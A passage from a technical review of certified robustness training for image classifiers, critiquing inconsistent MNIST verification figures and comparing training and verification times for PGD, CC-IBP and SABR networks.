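The MNIST results also contradict each other. A network that is robust on an image at ε = 0.08 must also be robust on it at ε = 0.01, so the verified share can't rise from 18% to 78% as ε grows if the network and images are the same. Each figure comes from a random sample of 512 images, but sampling error can explain only a few points of the difference. The 94% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the ordinary accuracy of De Palma's larger PGD-trained networks, so the percentages may leave out misclassified images.

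The study is therefore weak evidence against certified training. It more plausibly shows that a small network trained with PGD at a large ε can be easy to verify at a much smaller ε.

### Training and verification time

De Palma measured the training times and estimated the time to verify the full test sets from the first 500 images:

| Task | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
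|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.6 hours | 0.6 hours | 9.6 hours |
| CC-IBP training | 4.4 hours | 4.4 hours | 14.6 hours |
| Verifying the CC-IBP network | 19.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 44.7 hours |

CC-IBP takes longer than PGD training mainly because it needs more epochs. On CIFAR-10, it ran for 160 or 260 epochs, compared with 30 for PGD. Each epoch took 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as a PGD epoch, because computing the bounds takes little compute and two of the three set-ups used only a single-step attack.

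Verification can take several times as long as training, and tuning multiplies the time needed. Kaulen and colleagues made 300 training runs for each method and benchmark, and used fast incomplete verifiers to choose which networks to verify with exact search. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, exact search on the selected networks still took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 227 hours and did not change which networks ranked highest. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of repeatedly raising the time limit to prove robustness for a few more images.
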